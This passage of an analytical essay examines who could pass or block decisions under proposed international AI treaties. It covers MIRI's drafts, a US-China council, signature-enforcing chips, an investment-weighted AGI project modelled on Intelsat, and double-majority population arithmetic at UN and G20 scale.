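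The agreement's answer is that neither country should have to rely on the council to find out what the other is doing. Each runs its own verification effort with its own intelligence services, and the technical body must pass on to both of them everything it learns. The parties also promise not to interfere with one another's satellites and other remote monitoring. If the United States blocked an inspection, China would still have its own evidence, and the refusal itself would be informative. China could then withdraw or take action outside the council. Scher and colleagues point to the arms-control treaties between Washington and Moscow, under which each side was responsible for checking the other. (They also compare their council to the "NPT's Board of Governors". The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has no such board. The International Atomic Energy Agency has one, with 35 members, but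 it decides by majority or two-thirds and gives nobody a veto, so it is closer to the council in the book's treaty.)

They give three reasons for concentrating power this way. The United States and China lead in AI, and no agreement could work without both, so the voting rules should reflect that. The two distrust each other, and separate verification gives each the assurance it needs while limiting its autonomy as little as possible. Fewer members can also change the rules more easily as the technology changes. The council can expand, and the draft leaves it to negotiation which countries would join, on the grounds that powerful states will sign only if the agreement serves their security and economic interests.

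The argument about speed is stronger for the technical body than for the council. The technical body can act without waiting for a vote, but the council's two rival members must agree on everything, and they may well be slower than 15 countries that can vote after 24 hours. Expanding the council would slow it further, because under consensus every new member gets a veto. If Russia, India and the EU joined, the council would represent many more people, but any of its five members could block a decision and the others could not overrule it.

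According to MIRI's *Summary*, amendments need only consensus in the council, whose membership is "initially and perhaps ultimately" the United States and China. These two countries could therefore change other members' obligations without giving them a vote. Those members could leave with 12 months' notice, but they would have to help ensure that they did not keep the capacity to build superintelligence.

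This agreement is designed to let a few large actors dominate the AI body. The argument for this design is that an agreement restrains nobody if the two leading countries will not sign it.

### Votes that chips would count

Under both treaties, a government could lose a vote and train the model anyway if it was willing to face the consequences. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, consider AI chips that would make this harder by enforcing the outcome of the vote themselves.

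The proposed device puts a secure processor alongside an AI chip, in an enclosure that disables the device if somebody tampers with it. The processor stores rules and can prevent computations that break them, such as a training run above a certain size whose model has not passed safety checks. To change the rules, somebody has to install an update that carries the right cryptographic signatures. Only the holder of a secret key can produce such a signature, but anyone with the matching public key can check it. The manufacturer would load the voting states' public keys into each processor. A state would then vote for a new rule by signing it, and each processor would check whether enough states had signed.

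In the simplest version, every one of a small group of major states or blocs, which Aarne and Petrie call approvers, must sign a change. Any approver can therefore veto it, which makes it hard for one country or faction to use the rules for its own political ends. But a new restriction also has to wait until the approver least worried about the danger agrees to it. Adding approvers protects better against abuse, but it slows decisions and makes it more likely that one of them is very tolerant of risk. Smaller states could share a single signature as a bloc, which would give them a veto together but not individually.

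The alternative is a "k of n" rule, under which an update needs k of the n votes. States could have different numbers of votes, and Aarne and Petrie suggest that even a large multinational company might have enough leverage to obtain some. A state's number of votes could depend on its population, though Aarne and Petrie do not discuss this option.

They expect major states to resist any such rule unless they have enough votes to block an update alone. Otherwise, the rest could agree on rules that slowed down a type of chip or model used mainly in one country. They might do so because of an unrelated political dispute, or to force a country that led in AI to share its technology. Aarne and Petrie see no clear way to guarantee that the rules will be neutral, so they expect each major state to negotiate for what amounts to an approver's veto. (They put the number of votes needed to block at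 n − k, but this is one too few. If 65 votes out of 100 can pass an update, a state with 35 leaves exactly 65 for the others. It needs 36, or n − k + 1.)

This demand limits the possible voting rules. If passing an update takes a share *q* of the votes, a state can block it alone only if it holds more than 1 − *q*. If *m* states can each do this, their combined share is more than *m*(1 − *q*). Since that share cannot exceed 1, *q* must be greater than 1 − 1/*m*. Three states can each block alone only if the threshold is above two-thirds, and five only if it is above 80%. At the EU's threshold of 65%, at most two states could.

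A population test makes the demand even harder to meet, because the United States has about 4% of the world's people and could block a decision alone under that test only if the threshold were around 96%.

Aarne and Petrie also give the opposing argument, that if one danger of AI is a single state becoming too powerful, it may be desirable to let a supermajority overrule that state. Governments might accept such a rule if they were sufficiently unsure which of them it would be used against. There is little such uncertainty now. According to MIRI's summary, the United States and China lead the world in AI by a substantial margin, so those two governments can easily guess that the others would want to overrule them. The argument should appeal more to countries that are behind, but they have less to offer in return.

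The rules in these chips would also expire. Aarne and Petrie suggest a lifetime of about three months, so that owners can't avoid new restrictions by never installing them. A chip that hasn't been updated by then would lock, so a deadlock among the approvers would shut down chips in everyday use as well as those used for research. Under unanimity, one approver could refuse to sign and demand concessions from all the others. If it had secretly found a way around the controls on its own chips, it could also refuse to sign just to disable everyone else's.

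To reduce this danger, some smaller number of approvers could have the power to extend the existing rules. But the right number is hard to choose:

- If one signature is enough, a state can sign a stricter update along with everyone else, secretly extend the old rules, and go on using them in some of its own data centres. The chips running the old rules cannot tell that a newer update exists.
- If it takes a majority, a group can still hold out. With three approvers, any two could refuse an extension until the third gave them what they wanted.

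Chips could report which version of the rules they are running, but a government might claim that some chips were lost in transit. Another possible remedy is keeping each state's signing key inside a secure processor that will not sign two conflicting updates. Aarne and Petrie leave the details to further research.

Aarne and Petrie also consider fallback rules for chips whose update has expired, which would permit small computations and perhaps applications already known to be safe. A state that lost a vote under a k of n rule could then reject the new rules and still run much of its existing AI. This would make losing more bearable, though probably not for a major state that wanted to keep doing frontier research. They think fallback rules would be very difficult to build into early versions of the technology.

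Alternatively, one could welcome the veto. If AI research might endanger everyone, perhaps it should continue only while all the major parties consent. The veto would be easiest to defend if engineers could separate research chips from the chips that run hospitals and businesses, because a refusal to sign would then stop only the research.

### Proposals that do count people

The Harnessing AI Risk Initiative, a campaign that was holding talks with governments' UN missions in Geneva in 2024, does count population. It wants a group of states to convene an assembly to draft a treaty, with votes weighted mainly by population and GDP. The campaign includes GDP because countries differ so much in power and AI capability, and because more than three billion people cannot read or have no internet access. The assembly would have to bring literacy and internet access to nearly everyone in the participating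 countries within a set period, while GDP's weight in the votes fell to zero.

This is a single weighted vote, so a large economy can make up for a small population, which it can't do under a double majority. Suppose population and GDP counted equally, and a group of rich countries had 80% of the members' GDP but 25% of their people. The group would hold 52.5% of the votes and could win a simple majority. Under a double majority, it would fail the population test. As GDP's weight declined, the group's share would fall towards 25%, and a few very populous countries could gain control instead, because they wouldn't also need the support of a majority of states.

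Citizens of the participating states would elect 20% of the delegates directly, and another 5% would come from a random sample. Delegates from one country could therefore vote differently from each other, which the EU's rule does not allow. The initiative's model is the convention that drafted the US Constitution in 1787, although each state delegation had one vote regardless of population. The United States and China could join at any time, but neither could take part until the other had joined. The weighting applies to the assembly that would write the treaty. The treaty would then have to specify how the new AI Safety Agency, which would enforce the bans, made decisions.

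Most of the debate over these proposals has been about where to set the limits. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews the proposals published since 2023, including *A Narrow Path*, a plan by Andrea Miotti and three co-authors, and those of the campaign group PauseAI. It compares thresholds, audits, agreement types and verification methods, but has no section on how member states would vote. The thresholds at which regulation would begin differ by a factor of ten thousand, from 10²¹ FLOP in a treaty drafted by Miotti and Akash Wasil to 10²⁵ FLOP in PauseAI's plan. When experts disagree this widely, the power to change a threshold may matter more than the power to approve a particular training run. Under Miotti and Wasil's treaty, member states would meet at least once a year to review the threshold.

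Some of these plans would let a single international laboratory do training that they forbid to everyone else. In one version, only a Multinational AGI Consortium, or MAGIC, could train models above 10²⁴ FLOP. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people at all mental tasks.) Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* tentatively favors an international project over regulated private companies or a project led by the UN. With such a laboratory, the important votes would be those that governed it, and its founders could base each member's votes on the money it invested.

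Scholefield and colleagues themselves recommend the Conditional AI Safety Treaty, under which AI safety institutes, the public bodies that test AI, would set the threshold and evaluate the models above it. If the institutes found an unacceptable risk, the member states would have to ensure that development paused. Governments would not vote on individual models, and the treaty makes no exception for a laboratory.

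Even when experts make the decision, the question of who can block it remains. The recommended provisions include no rule for disagreements between the institutes. The review also notes that the most thorough tests require access to a model's inner workings, and that for security reasons an institute may be able to run them only on models from its own country. The institutes would therefore probably have to accept one another's results. In practice, the American and Chinese institutes would each judge their own country's models, which would give each leading country the decisive say over its own developers without a formal veto.

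The table compares the proposals that have a definite voting rule.

| Proposal and decision | Who can pass it | Who can block it | If there is no decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| If Anyone Builds It: exemption for larger runs | 10 of 15 council members, if the director-general judges the activity safe | Any 6 members, or the director-general | The ban stays |
| Same treaty: run of 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | The agency | The agency | Approved after 30 days, unless the agency takes more time |
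| Same treaty: change to the limits | A majority of members voting, on the Secretariat's proposal | Half of the members voting, or the Secretariat | The old limits stay, and an emergency change lapses after 30 days |
| Same treaty: inspection | 8 of 15 council members | Any 8 members | No inspection |
| Same treaty: amendment | All parties | Any one party | No change, unless the council recommended it and nobody objects within 90 days |
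| Scher and colleagues: run of 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | US and Chinese inspectors together | Either inspector | The run cannot start |
| Same agreement: exemption for larger runs | The technical body | The United States or China | The ban stays |
| Same agreement: inspection or amendment | The United States and China together | Either country | No inspection or change |
| Aarne and Petrie: new chip rules, all must sign | All approvers | Any one approver | The old rules expire and the chips lock, unless enough approvers extend them |
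| Same scheme: new chip rules, k of n | Any group with k votes | Any group with n − k + 1 votes | The same |
| Harnessing AI Risk Initiative: text of a treaty | A majority or supermajority of votes weighted by population and GDP | Members with enough of the weighted votes to prevent that | No treaty |

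## How would votes weighted by investment work?

Forethought's plan for an international AI laboratory would give countries votes in proportion to their investment, and the United States would hold 52% of the equity. Members would agree to stop training frontier models anywhere else, so the laboratory's votes would largely decide which of the biggest training runs take place. MacAskill (2026), in *My favourite version of an international AGI project*, presents the plan as work in progress and expects many of its details to be wrong, but they are worth working through because the plan gives exact shares and thresholds.

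His model is Intelsat, an organisation that the United States and its allies founded in 1964 to build a worldwide network of communications satellites. Intelsat started with an American majority. Its members later replaced that arrangement with a rule very like the EU's, including a version of the four-state minimum.

### What 52% can do

The AI project would have nine founding members. The United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand already share intelligence with each other, and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany are essential to the supply of advanced chips.

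The eight founders other than the United States would have 15% of the equity between them. The plan reserves another 10% for countries "in good standing", meaning those that have not attacked a member or trained very large models without permission. It divides half of this 10% equally among those countries and the other half by population, which it uses nowhere else. India, with more than a sixth of the world's population, would receive about 1% of the equity. The remaining 23% would be for sale, in stages, to other countries, companies and individuals.

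Most decisions need a simple majority of the votes. Major decisions need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders (six of the nine). This is a double majority with money in place of population. But the founders' test is narrower than the EU's states test, because only the original nine count. China could join and gain votes by investing, but its consent would never count towards the six.

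The table assumes that countries buy all of the 23% and that every share carries a vote.

| Decision | Can the United States pass it alone? | Can the United States block it alone? | Who else can block it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Yes | Yes | Nobody |
| Major | No, it needs five other founders and another 14.7% of the votes | Yes | Any four founders, or countries with more than a third of the votes |

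The American allies get most of their power from the founders' test, which would let any four of the other eight founders block a major decision, however little they had invested. On votes alone, all eight together could not block one even with the support of every country in good standing, because that would give them only 25% of the votes. They would also need the support of countries that had bought more than a third of the shares for sale.

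Under the draft treaty in the plan's appendix, the major decisions are the choice of company to do the work, limits on the values and loyalties that developers give the AI, the deployment of a model, the release of its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), enforcement, and amendments to the treaty. This list matters for a body that oversees training because it omits approving a training run and changing the training threshold, which would therefore be ordinary decisions. Forethought sets that threshold at 10²⁷ FLOP, a thousand times the limit in the two MIRI drafts.

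The United States could approve an American company's training run above the threshold without anyone else's vote, refuse a German company's, or raise the limit for everybody. A member training outside the project would have to accept oversight to check that its model could not automate much of AI research. But the United States could block enforcement of that condition alone, because enforcing it is a major decision. The allies would have more control after training, when they could refuse to deploy the model. They might also restrict training indirectly, because development has to follow a safety policy that needs two-thirds of the votes.

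### Shares without votes

Companies can buy equity and take a share of the profits, but only countries can vote. Forethought includes companies in order to raise more capital and make the plan more acceptable to the private sector. But company purchases would reduce the number of votes without reducing the American holding.

If companies bought the whole 23%, countries would hold voting shares equal to 77% of the equity. The United States would hold 52 of those 77 percentage points, or 67.5% of the votes, and would pass the two-thirds test alone. It would have exactly two-thirds of the votes if companies owned 22% of the equity.

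Companies might never buy that much, but the United States would have two-thirds of the votes even if nobody did. The project sells the 23% in stages, and unsold shares presumably carry no votes. If so, the United States would start with 67.5% of the votes and fall below two-thirds only as other countries bought shares.

The 10% for countries in good standing may not carry votes either. The draft treaty lists influence over decisions among the benefits of membership, but promises non-members only profits, trade, access to AI models and commitments about their sovereignty. If none of that 10% carried votes, companies would need to buy only 12% of the equity to bring the United States to two-thirds of the votes.

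| Equity without votes | American share of the votes |
|---|---|
| None | 52.0% |
| The 10% for countries in good standing | 57.8% |
| Half of the 23% for sale | 58.8% |
| All of the 23% | 67.5% |
| All of the 23% and the 10% | 77.6% |

Once the United States had two-thirds of the votes, the founders' test would be the only check on its major decisions. But the draft treaty leaves out this test and requires only two-thirds of the "vote share". Under the draft, the United States could deploy a model, choose the contractor or amend the treaty without any other country's agreement.

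The two-thirds rule could also mean two-thirds of all the equity, including shares without votes, in which case sales to companies would have the opposite effect. With 23% in company hands, supporters would need 66.7 of the 77 points that carry votes, so opponents with just over 10 could block. The eight other founders, with 15 points between them, could do this through the equity test alone. The same sale could mean that the United States no longer needs its allies' votes, or it could give them a veto, depending on whether the treaty counts non-voting shares. The draft treaty does not settle this, and neither do the notes in Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, a version of the plan with its full footnotes. Writing the founders' test into the treaty would keep some check on the United States under either reading.

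### Intelsat's first bargain

Intelsat's first voting rule avoided this problem by requiring the votes in favour to exceed the largest member's vote by a fixed margin. The *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (UK Treaty Series, 1966) contains the rule and the original voting shares, which were 61% for the United States, 30.5% for European countries, and 8.5% for Canada, Australia and Japan combined. The shares also set what each member paid. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), they were based on estimates of telephone traffic that counted long-distance domestic calls, which favoured the United States because it included Hawaii.

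A committee ran the system. Its members were the larger investors and groups of smaller ones that had pooled their shares. The committee was supposed to seek unanimity, but if that failed, a majority of the votes cast could settle ordinary matters. On 14 important matters, including the type of satellite, budgets, large contracts and launches, supporters needed at least 12.5 points more than the largest member had. The United States had 61 points, so they needed 73.5. The other members had only 39, so none of these measures could pass without the United States. Even with Canada, Australia and Japan, the United States still needed at least four points from Europe, which Britain, France or West Germany could each supply.

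If the committee had not decided after 60 days, the margin fell to 8.5 points for the first global satellite system and for the budgets, contracts and launches needed to build it. Canada, Australia and Japan together held exactly 8.5 points. A united Europe could therefore hold up a launch for two months, but after that it needed one of those three countries on its side to keep blocking it. Forethought reports that the United States had insisted on bringing the three into the negotiations as a counterweight to the Europeans.

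A fixed margin of this kind would also suit the AI project. Even if companies owned every share for sale, with a 12.5-point margin the United States would always need the support of countries holding 12.5% of the equity, however large its own stake became.

New members could take up to 17% of Intelsat's votes, with everyone else's share shrinking in proportion. This would leave the United States with at least 50.6%, based on the original share of 61.0% listed in the treaty's annex. (Forethought puts the original share at 60.1%, which would have shrunk to just under half.) In practice, members took most decisions unanimously.

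The United States accepted these limits because it wanted to move quickly. It was losing the space race but led in communications satellites, and it hoped that a shared network would win friends in developing countries. It also wanted to get ahead of the telephone company AT&T, which planned a system mainly for rich countries. The most important decision, which type of satellite to use, would come early, so early control mattered more to the United States than lasting control. The United States kept the United Nations out of the talks, partly because it expected developing countries to demand one vote per country.

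The European governments had less choice. They considered threatening to build a rival system, but lacked the technology. Instead they negotiated as a group, and gained access to the satellites and inventions, a chance to compete for contracts, and a promise to renegotiate the whole arrangement. The State Department's *Position Paper for the United States Delegation*, written for a meeting in Rome in February 1964, had predicted that American bargaining power might be at its peak in the system's first years. It also suggested that Europe might demand assurances about the later structure in return for letting an American company, Comsat, manage the system in the meantime.

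The agreement set 1 January 1970 as the target date for permanent rules, but the first rules stayed in force until the members agreed on new ones, so delay favoured the United States. The new rules took effect in February 1973, three years late.

### How the United States lost its majority

By late 1968 American officials had concluded that they could not keep their veto. In *INTELSAT Conference Issues*, a working paper for the coming conference, Doyle and Miller (1968) reported a joint European demand that the largest investor should not be able to impose or prevent a decision, either alone or with one or two of the next largest. They thought the members could meet this demand either by cutting the American vote or by leaving the votes unchanged and adding a rule that one, two or three members could not block a decision.

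Doyle and Miller much preferred the second, because it would not reduce the United States' power to pass measures. They thought a ban on blocking by any two members would barely limit its power to block, since it could almost always find two or more others unwilling to overrule it on an important matter. They also suggested that the United States trade its veto for something useful, such as a guarantee that Comsat would stay on as manager for some years.

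The United States ended up accepting both changes. The text of the permanent agreement in JAXA's *Article IX*, on the website of Japan's space agency, caps any governor's vote at 40% of the total and shares the excess equally among the other governors. Each governor represents a large investor or a group of small ones, and the agreement aims for about 20 of them. The board can pass a substantive decision in either of two ways:

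- At least four governors support it, and they have two-thirds of the votes.
- All the governors except three support it, however few votes they have.

The second route has the same effect as the EU's four-state minimum, which also lets all the members except three pass a proposal. Intelsat's members agreed on this rule to limit their richest member, more than thirty years before the EU adopted it to limit its most populous ones. With 40% of the votes, the United States could still block a decision at Intelsat, but only if three other governors joined it, and these could be the three smallest. The first route requires a minimum number of supporting governors. Without this requirement, the United States and two large partners might have passed decisions by themselves. The EU does not need it because its states test already requires 15 supporters.

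Under the agreement in the United Nations Treaty Series (1981), Intelsat also tied each member's investment, and so its votes, to its use of the satellites. A country whose traffic grew would gain votes without a new negotiation. An Assembly of member states, with one vote each, considered general policy. According to Forethought, amending the treaty required either two-thirds of the states with two-thirds of the investment, or 85% of the states regardless of investment. Large investors could therefore delay an amendment but could not stop one that 85% of the states supported.

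Of the 79 member states, 73 approved the new arrangements and none voted against, according to The American Presidency Project. The same negotiations weakened Intelsat's monopoly by adding a procedure for countries that wanted to set up separate systems, although the first agreement had aimed at a single global one. Regional systems and undersea cables later took much of Intelsat's business, and its members privatised it in 2001. A laboratory for AGI would depend much more on its monopoly than Intelsat did, because it is partly meant to let the developers slow down without a competitor overtaking them.

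### The case for giving one country most of the votes

Forethought argues that the United States would refuse to join on weaker terms. The country leads in AI, and the most likely alternative to an international project is one that the United States controls entirely, through its government or its companies. Even a limited say for eight allies would be an improvement on that. A majority holder can also settle routine questions quickly, which might matter if AI were advancing very fast.

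The allies could bargain for admission by threatening to withhold equipment, sell to China or keep their researchers at home. The Netherlands, for example, makes machines for which chip factories have no substitute. In return, the United States would get help with the cost, access to foreign talent and a more secure supply of chips. The allies would avoid being shut out of a technology that might leave them powerless.

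Some evidence suggests that rich countries will accept a small share of the votes. Forethought points out that Britain and the Netherlands joined the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank with about 3% and 1% of the votes. But members of a development bank mainly risk money. The same review associates weighted voting with lower compliance and a higher risk that strong members will exploit weak ones.

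MacAskill's plan tries to back up the allies' votes with physical controls. The United States would host half of the data centres, so it might seize them once the project had built AGI. To prevent this, the leaders of all the founding countries would have access to switches that could shut down the data centres. Engineers would also encrypt the model's weights and divide them among the founders, so that no one could use them until six of the nine agreed. This would enforce the founders' test even if the United States ignored a vote. But Forethought concedes in a footnote that the United States might reject the switches, and offers a milder version in which each founder could destroy only its own chips.

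Like Intelsat's first agreement, the draft treaty is temporary. Members would replace it within five years of developing AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. The promise to renegotiate was valuable at Intelsat because everyone expected the American lead to shrink, but AGI could widen that lead. Forethought acknowledges that the United States might be less willing to trade away later influence if it became more dominant. It might also stop depending on foreign suppliers once it owned enough chips. The allies would then be renegotiating from a weaker position, and the draft has no rule for what happens if the talks fail.

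Forethought calls the choice of founders "unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population". The nine founders have about 9% of the world's people and would hold 67% of the equity. China is excluded on the assumption that the United States would object. Scher and colleagues, by contrast, would give China a veto equal to the American one. The defence of the choice is that nothing fairer is feasible, assuming the project needs the United States and the United States would not accept less influence.

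Intelsat's history only partly supports that second assumption. The United States did insist on a majority of the votes in 1964, when it could have built the network alone. Seven years later it agreed to a 40% cap on its votes and gave up its veto, but by then it had chosen the satellites and the network covered the globe.

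## Who could pass and who could block a decision if the rule were applied worldwide?

None of the treaties drafted for AI would require a majority of both states and people, but population figures show what such a rule would do. Suppose all 193 UN members joined an AI oversight body. Their projected population in 2026 is about 8.25 billion, according to Worldometer's *Population by country*, which uses UN data. The UN still lists the 2024 edition of its population estimates as the latest.

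The body could use a simple double majority, which requires the support of more than half of the states, representing more than half of the population. Or it could copy the EU's Lisbon thresholds of 55% of states and 65% of the population, with at least four states needed to block. With 193 states, the Lisbon thresholds would require the support of at least 107.

| | Simple double majority | Lisbon thresholds |
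|---|---|---|
| To pass a proposal | 97 states with more than 4.13 billion people | 107 states with at least 5.37 billion people, or any 190 states |
| To block by number of states | 97 states | 87 states |
| To block by population | States with at least 4.13 billion people | At least four states with more than 2.89 billion people |

As in the EU, an abstention or an absence has the same effect as a vote against.

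### Seven groups of states

No group in the next table could pass a proposal alone under either version of the rule. The fourth column shows what each group would still need under the simple double majority, the easier of the two.

| Group | States | Share of people | Still needed to pass (simple) | Can it block? (simple) | Can it block? (Lisbon) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The seven most populous | 7 | 51.4% | 90 states | Yes | Yes |
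| The 97 least populous | 97 | 3.5% | More than 46.5% of people | Yes | Yes |
| The 87 least populous | 87 | 2.4% | 10 states and more than 47.5% of people | No | Yes |
| India and China | 2 | 35.01% | 95 states and 15% of people | No | Only with two other states |
| India, China and the United States | 3 | 39.2% | 94 states and 10.8% of people | No | Only with one other state |
| The United States and China | 2 | 21.3% | 95 states and 28.7% of people | No | No |
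| The United States with the EU, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Canada and Australia | 33 | 13.4% | 64 states and 36.6% of people | No | No |

The seven most populous states are India, China, the United States, Indonesia, Pakistan, Nigeria and Brazil. Without Brazil, the group would have just under 49% of the world's people.

The states test protects very small populations. The 97 least populous members, from Hungary down to Tuvalu, have 285 million people, slightly fewer than Indonesia. Under the Lisbon thresholds, 87 states are enough to block a decision, and the 87 smallest have 202 million people, fewer than Brazil. They make up 2.4% of the world's population, whereas the smallest group that can block on the states test in the EU has nearly 10% of the EU's population.

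Large states could also win small states' votes cheaply by offering aid or trade. Under the simple rule, the seven most populous states could pass a proposal with the support of the 90 least populous, which have only 2.7% of the world's people. The other 96 states, with 46% of the people, could not block it.

The United States and China together could not block a decision. To exceed 35% of the world's population without India, they would need at least five more states, such as Indonesia, Pakistan, Nigeria, Brazil and Bangladesh. The United States and its 32 partners are even further from a block. They could block by adding another 54 states or by reaching the population threshold, but even with India and Indonesia they would be about 16 million people short of that threshold.

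The Lisbon thresholds are also much harder to meet with 193 members than with 27. If every government tossed a coin, 15 or more of 27 would vote yes about 35% of the time, but 107 or more of 193 would do so only about 7.5% of the time, because the share of yes votes tends to be closer to half when more governments vote. Adding the population test lowers the chance of passing a proposal to about 2%, compared with 13.2% in the EU. The simple double majority would pass about 30%. Real governments don't toss coins, but a worldwide body that copied the EU's percentages would find it harder to pass decisions than the EU does.

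India and China both vote yes in nearly all of the divisions in that 2%. Neither has a formal veto, since the other 192 states could easily outvote either one. But when the rest of the world is split, a proposal usually needs both countries' support. Petróczy and Csató begin their study with a 1946 warning from the British scientist Lionel Penrose, who thought that votes in proportion to population would give the representatives of large nations in a world assembly too much power.

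### A margin of 600,000 people

India has 1,476.6 million people and China has 1,412.9 million. Their total is about 600,000 more than 35% of the population of the UN's members. A blocking minority needs at least four states, so they could not block a proposal alone, but they could do so with any two other states, even Nauru and Tuvalu, which have about 21,000 people between them.

Such a narrow margin depends on how the body counts people:

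- Worldometer lists Hong Kong and Macao separately. If the body counted them as part of China, the margin would grow to about 6 million.
- If it measured shares against the whole population of the world, including territories that have no seat at the UN, India and China would have only 34.8%. INED's *All countries*, from the French institute for population studies, puts that total at 8,301 million.
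- India has not completed a census since 2011, so the error in its figure is probably many times larger than the margin.

The margin is short-lived. India is growing by nearly 13 million people a year and China is shrinking by about 3 million, while the world is growing by about 69 million. To keep 35% of the total, the two together would have to grow by 24 million a year, but they are growing by fewer than 10 million. At these rates, their share fell below 35% within weeks of mid-2026, the date of the figures.

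A body that updated its figures once a year, as the EU does, would therefore have India and China above the line for 2026 and about 14 million people below it for 2027. They could still block a proposal with two partners, but only if the partners had about 14 million people between them, as Nepal and Bhutan do but Nauru and Tuvalu do not. This is a small change in practice, but it means the choice of statistics could decide a close vote, so the founders would do well to agree on a source before anyone knows which votes will be close.

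### How the four-state minimum scales up

Four states are about 15% of the EU's members but would be 2% of a worldwide body's. Requiring at least four states to block a proposal would still have one large effect. Any 190 states could pass a proposal, even over the objections of India, China and the United States, which have 39% of the world's people. As in the EU, one more opponent of any size would be enough for those three to block it.

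On the 2026 figures, the four-state minimum cancels 192 blocking groups: India and China as a pair, and that pair with each of the other 191 states. It cancels no others, because no three states can pass 35% of the population unless they include both. India and China together have about the same share of the world's people as Germany and France have of the EU's, but the third-largest member has a much smaller share, with the United States at 4% of the world's people and Italy at 13% of the EU's. If either India or China stayed out of the body, the smallest group that could block on population would have five states, so the four-state minimum would have no effect.

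One way to adapt the clause is to keep the EU's proportion of four states out of 27. For 193 states that comes to 28.6, so a block would need at least 29. India and China would then have to find 27 partners instead of two. Those partners could be very small, since the 27 smallest members have fewer than 5 million people between them. But persuading 27 governments is much harder than persuading two, and opponents would have more chances to win one of them back.

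Under the higher minimum, states with a large majority of the world's people could be outvoted, because if 28 states cannot block a proposal, any 165 can pass it, whatever their population.

| Minimum number of states in a block | States that can pass a proposal regardless of population | Largest share of people they could override |
|---|---|---|
| 4 of 27 (the EU) | 24 | 47% |
| 4 of 193 | 190 | 39% |
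| 29 of 193 | 165 | 76% |

The 28 most populous states, from India to Colombia, have about 76% of the world's people. If blocking a decision required at least 29 states, the other 165 could overrule them. In the EU, this kind of clause stops three large governments from blocking a decision by themselves. At this size, it would almost abolish the population test whenever the smaller states agreed.

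The EU's formula for votes in which only some members take part would give a very different result. It requires a blocking group to have one state more than the smallest group that could exceed 35% of the population. On the 2026 figures, two states could exceed 35%, so a block would need three. On the 2027 figures, India and China together would fall short of 35% without a third country, such as the United States, so the minimum would rise to four.

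The formula prevents the very largest states from blocking on their own by requiring at least one more state to join them. A proportional minimum goes further and requires a block to have broad support among governments. A body worried about a few large states would have to decide how much help they should need to block a decision, and it could not take the answer from the EU's rule because its membership would be seven times as large.

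### Smaller bodies

Many proposals for AI oversight would start with fewer countries. The G20, where Britain hopes to agree its compact on AI, has 19 national members plus the European Union and the African Union. The national members are a useful test case because they include most of the large economies and 4.77 billion people.

A simple double majority of the 19 states would need ten states and more than half of the people. The Lisbon thresholds would need 11 states and 65% of the people, or any 16 states. Under the Lisbon thresholds, any nine states could block a decision, as could four that together have more than 35% of the people.

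| Group within the G20 | States | Share of people | Can it block? (simple) | Can it block? (Lisbon) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India and China | 2 | 60.6% | Yes | Only with two other states |
| The United States and China | 2 | 36.9% | No | Only with two other states |
| India, China and the United States | 3 | 67.9% | Yes | Only with one other state |
| The United States with Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea and Australia | 9 | 18.2% | No, one state short | Yes |

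Among 193 states, India and China could not block a proposal on their own, but among 19 they could block any proposal under the simple rule. The Lisbon thresholds would remove that power despite setting a higher bar for population, because, unlike the simple rule, they require at least four states to block a proposal. The other 17 states, with 39% of the people, could then pass a proposal that both India and China opposed.

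The United States and its allies gain from the smaller membership for a different reason. They are 33 of the 193 states in the UN but nine of the 19 in the G20, which is enough to block a decision under the Lisbon thresholds even though they have only 18% of the people. The states test is supposed to protect small countries, but the G20 has none, so the test gives the United States and its allies this blocking power instead.

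A treaty among the leading AI countries might have an even narrower membership. Suppose only China joined the United States and its 32 partners. China would be one of 34 states but would have 56% of the population. Under a simple double majority, it could block any proposal alone. Under the Lisbon thresholds, any 31 states could pass a proposal, so the other 33 could overrule China on everything. Adding India would not help China much, because the other 33 states could still overrule both.

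China would presumably refuse to join on those terms, and the United States would probably refuse the simple rule. The four-state minimum seems a minor safeguard in a body of 193 members, but it would be the most important clause in a body of 34. Choosing the founding members therefore influences the results at least as much as choosing the thresholds. Later applications would raise the same problem, since each new member changes every other member's share of both the states and the population.

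### Population change by 2050

Visic, in *Population Projections by Country to 2100*, tabulates the UN's central projection, in which the world's population rises to 9.66 billion in 2050. India would have 1,680 million people and China 1,260 million. As shares of the world total, including territories without a seat, the main changes are these:

| Group | 2026 | 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| India and China | 34.8% | 30.4% |
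| India, China and the United States | 39.0% | 34.4% |
| The United States and China | 21.2% | 17.0% |
| The United States with the EU, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Canada and Australia | 13.4% | 11.4% |

If the projection is right, no three states would have more than 35% of the world's people in 2050, so the four-state minimum would no longer stop any block. India, China and the United States would be close enough to 35% that a modest error in the projection could put them back above it. The UN's 95% range for the world total alone runs from 9.42 to 9.90 billion. The projected fall in India and China's combined share is much more reliable, because China's population is already shrinking. It would take eight or nine countries, instead of seven, to make up half the world's population, and Ethiopia and the Democratic Republic of the Congo would be among them.

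About two-thirds of the growth would be in Africa, whose share of the world's population would rise from 19% to about 26% by 2050. Africa has 54 UN members, so an African bloc would be 33 states short of a block on the states test. Even in 2050 it would be more than nine points short on the population test, but one large partner could make up that difference. Under the Lisbon thresholds, African states could already block narrowly with either India or China, with a combined population share of about 37% or 36%. In 2050 they would have about 43% with India and 39% with China. Africa's weight on the population test would grow without any amendment, but it would still have 54 votes on the states test.

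### Do these groups vote together?

Given the population figures, India, China and any two other states could certainly block a proposal in 2026 under the Lisbon thresholds, while the United States and China could not block one by themselves. However, recent votes on AI in the UN General Assembly suggest that several of the groups considered here would not vote together.

The group of 33 around the United States split in February 2026, when the Assembly appointed its scientific panel on AI. The vote was 117 to 2, with only Paraguay joining the United States in opposition (United Nations, *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*). American allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did Russia and China (WTOP, *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence*, 2026). The American delegate called the panel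 an overreach of the UN's mandate, while the EU's members and several other American allies welcomed it in a joint statement.

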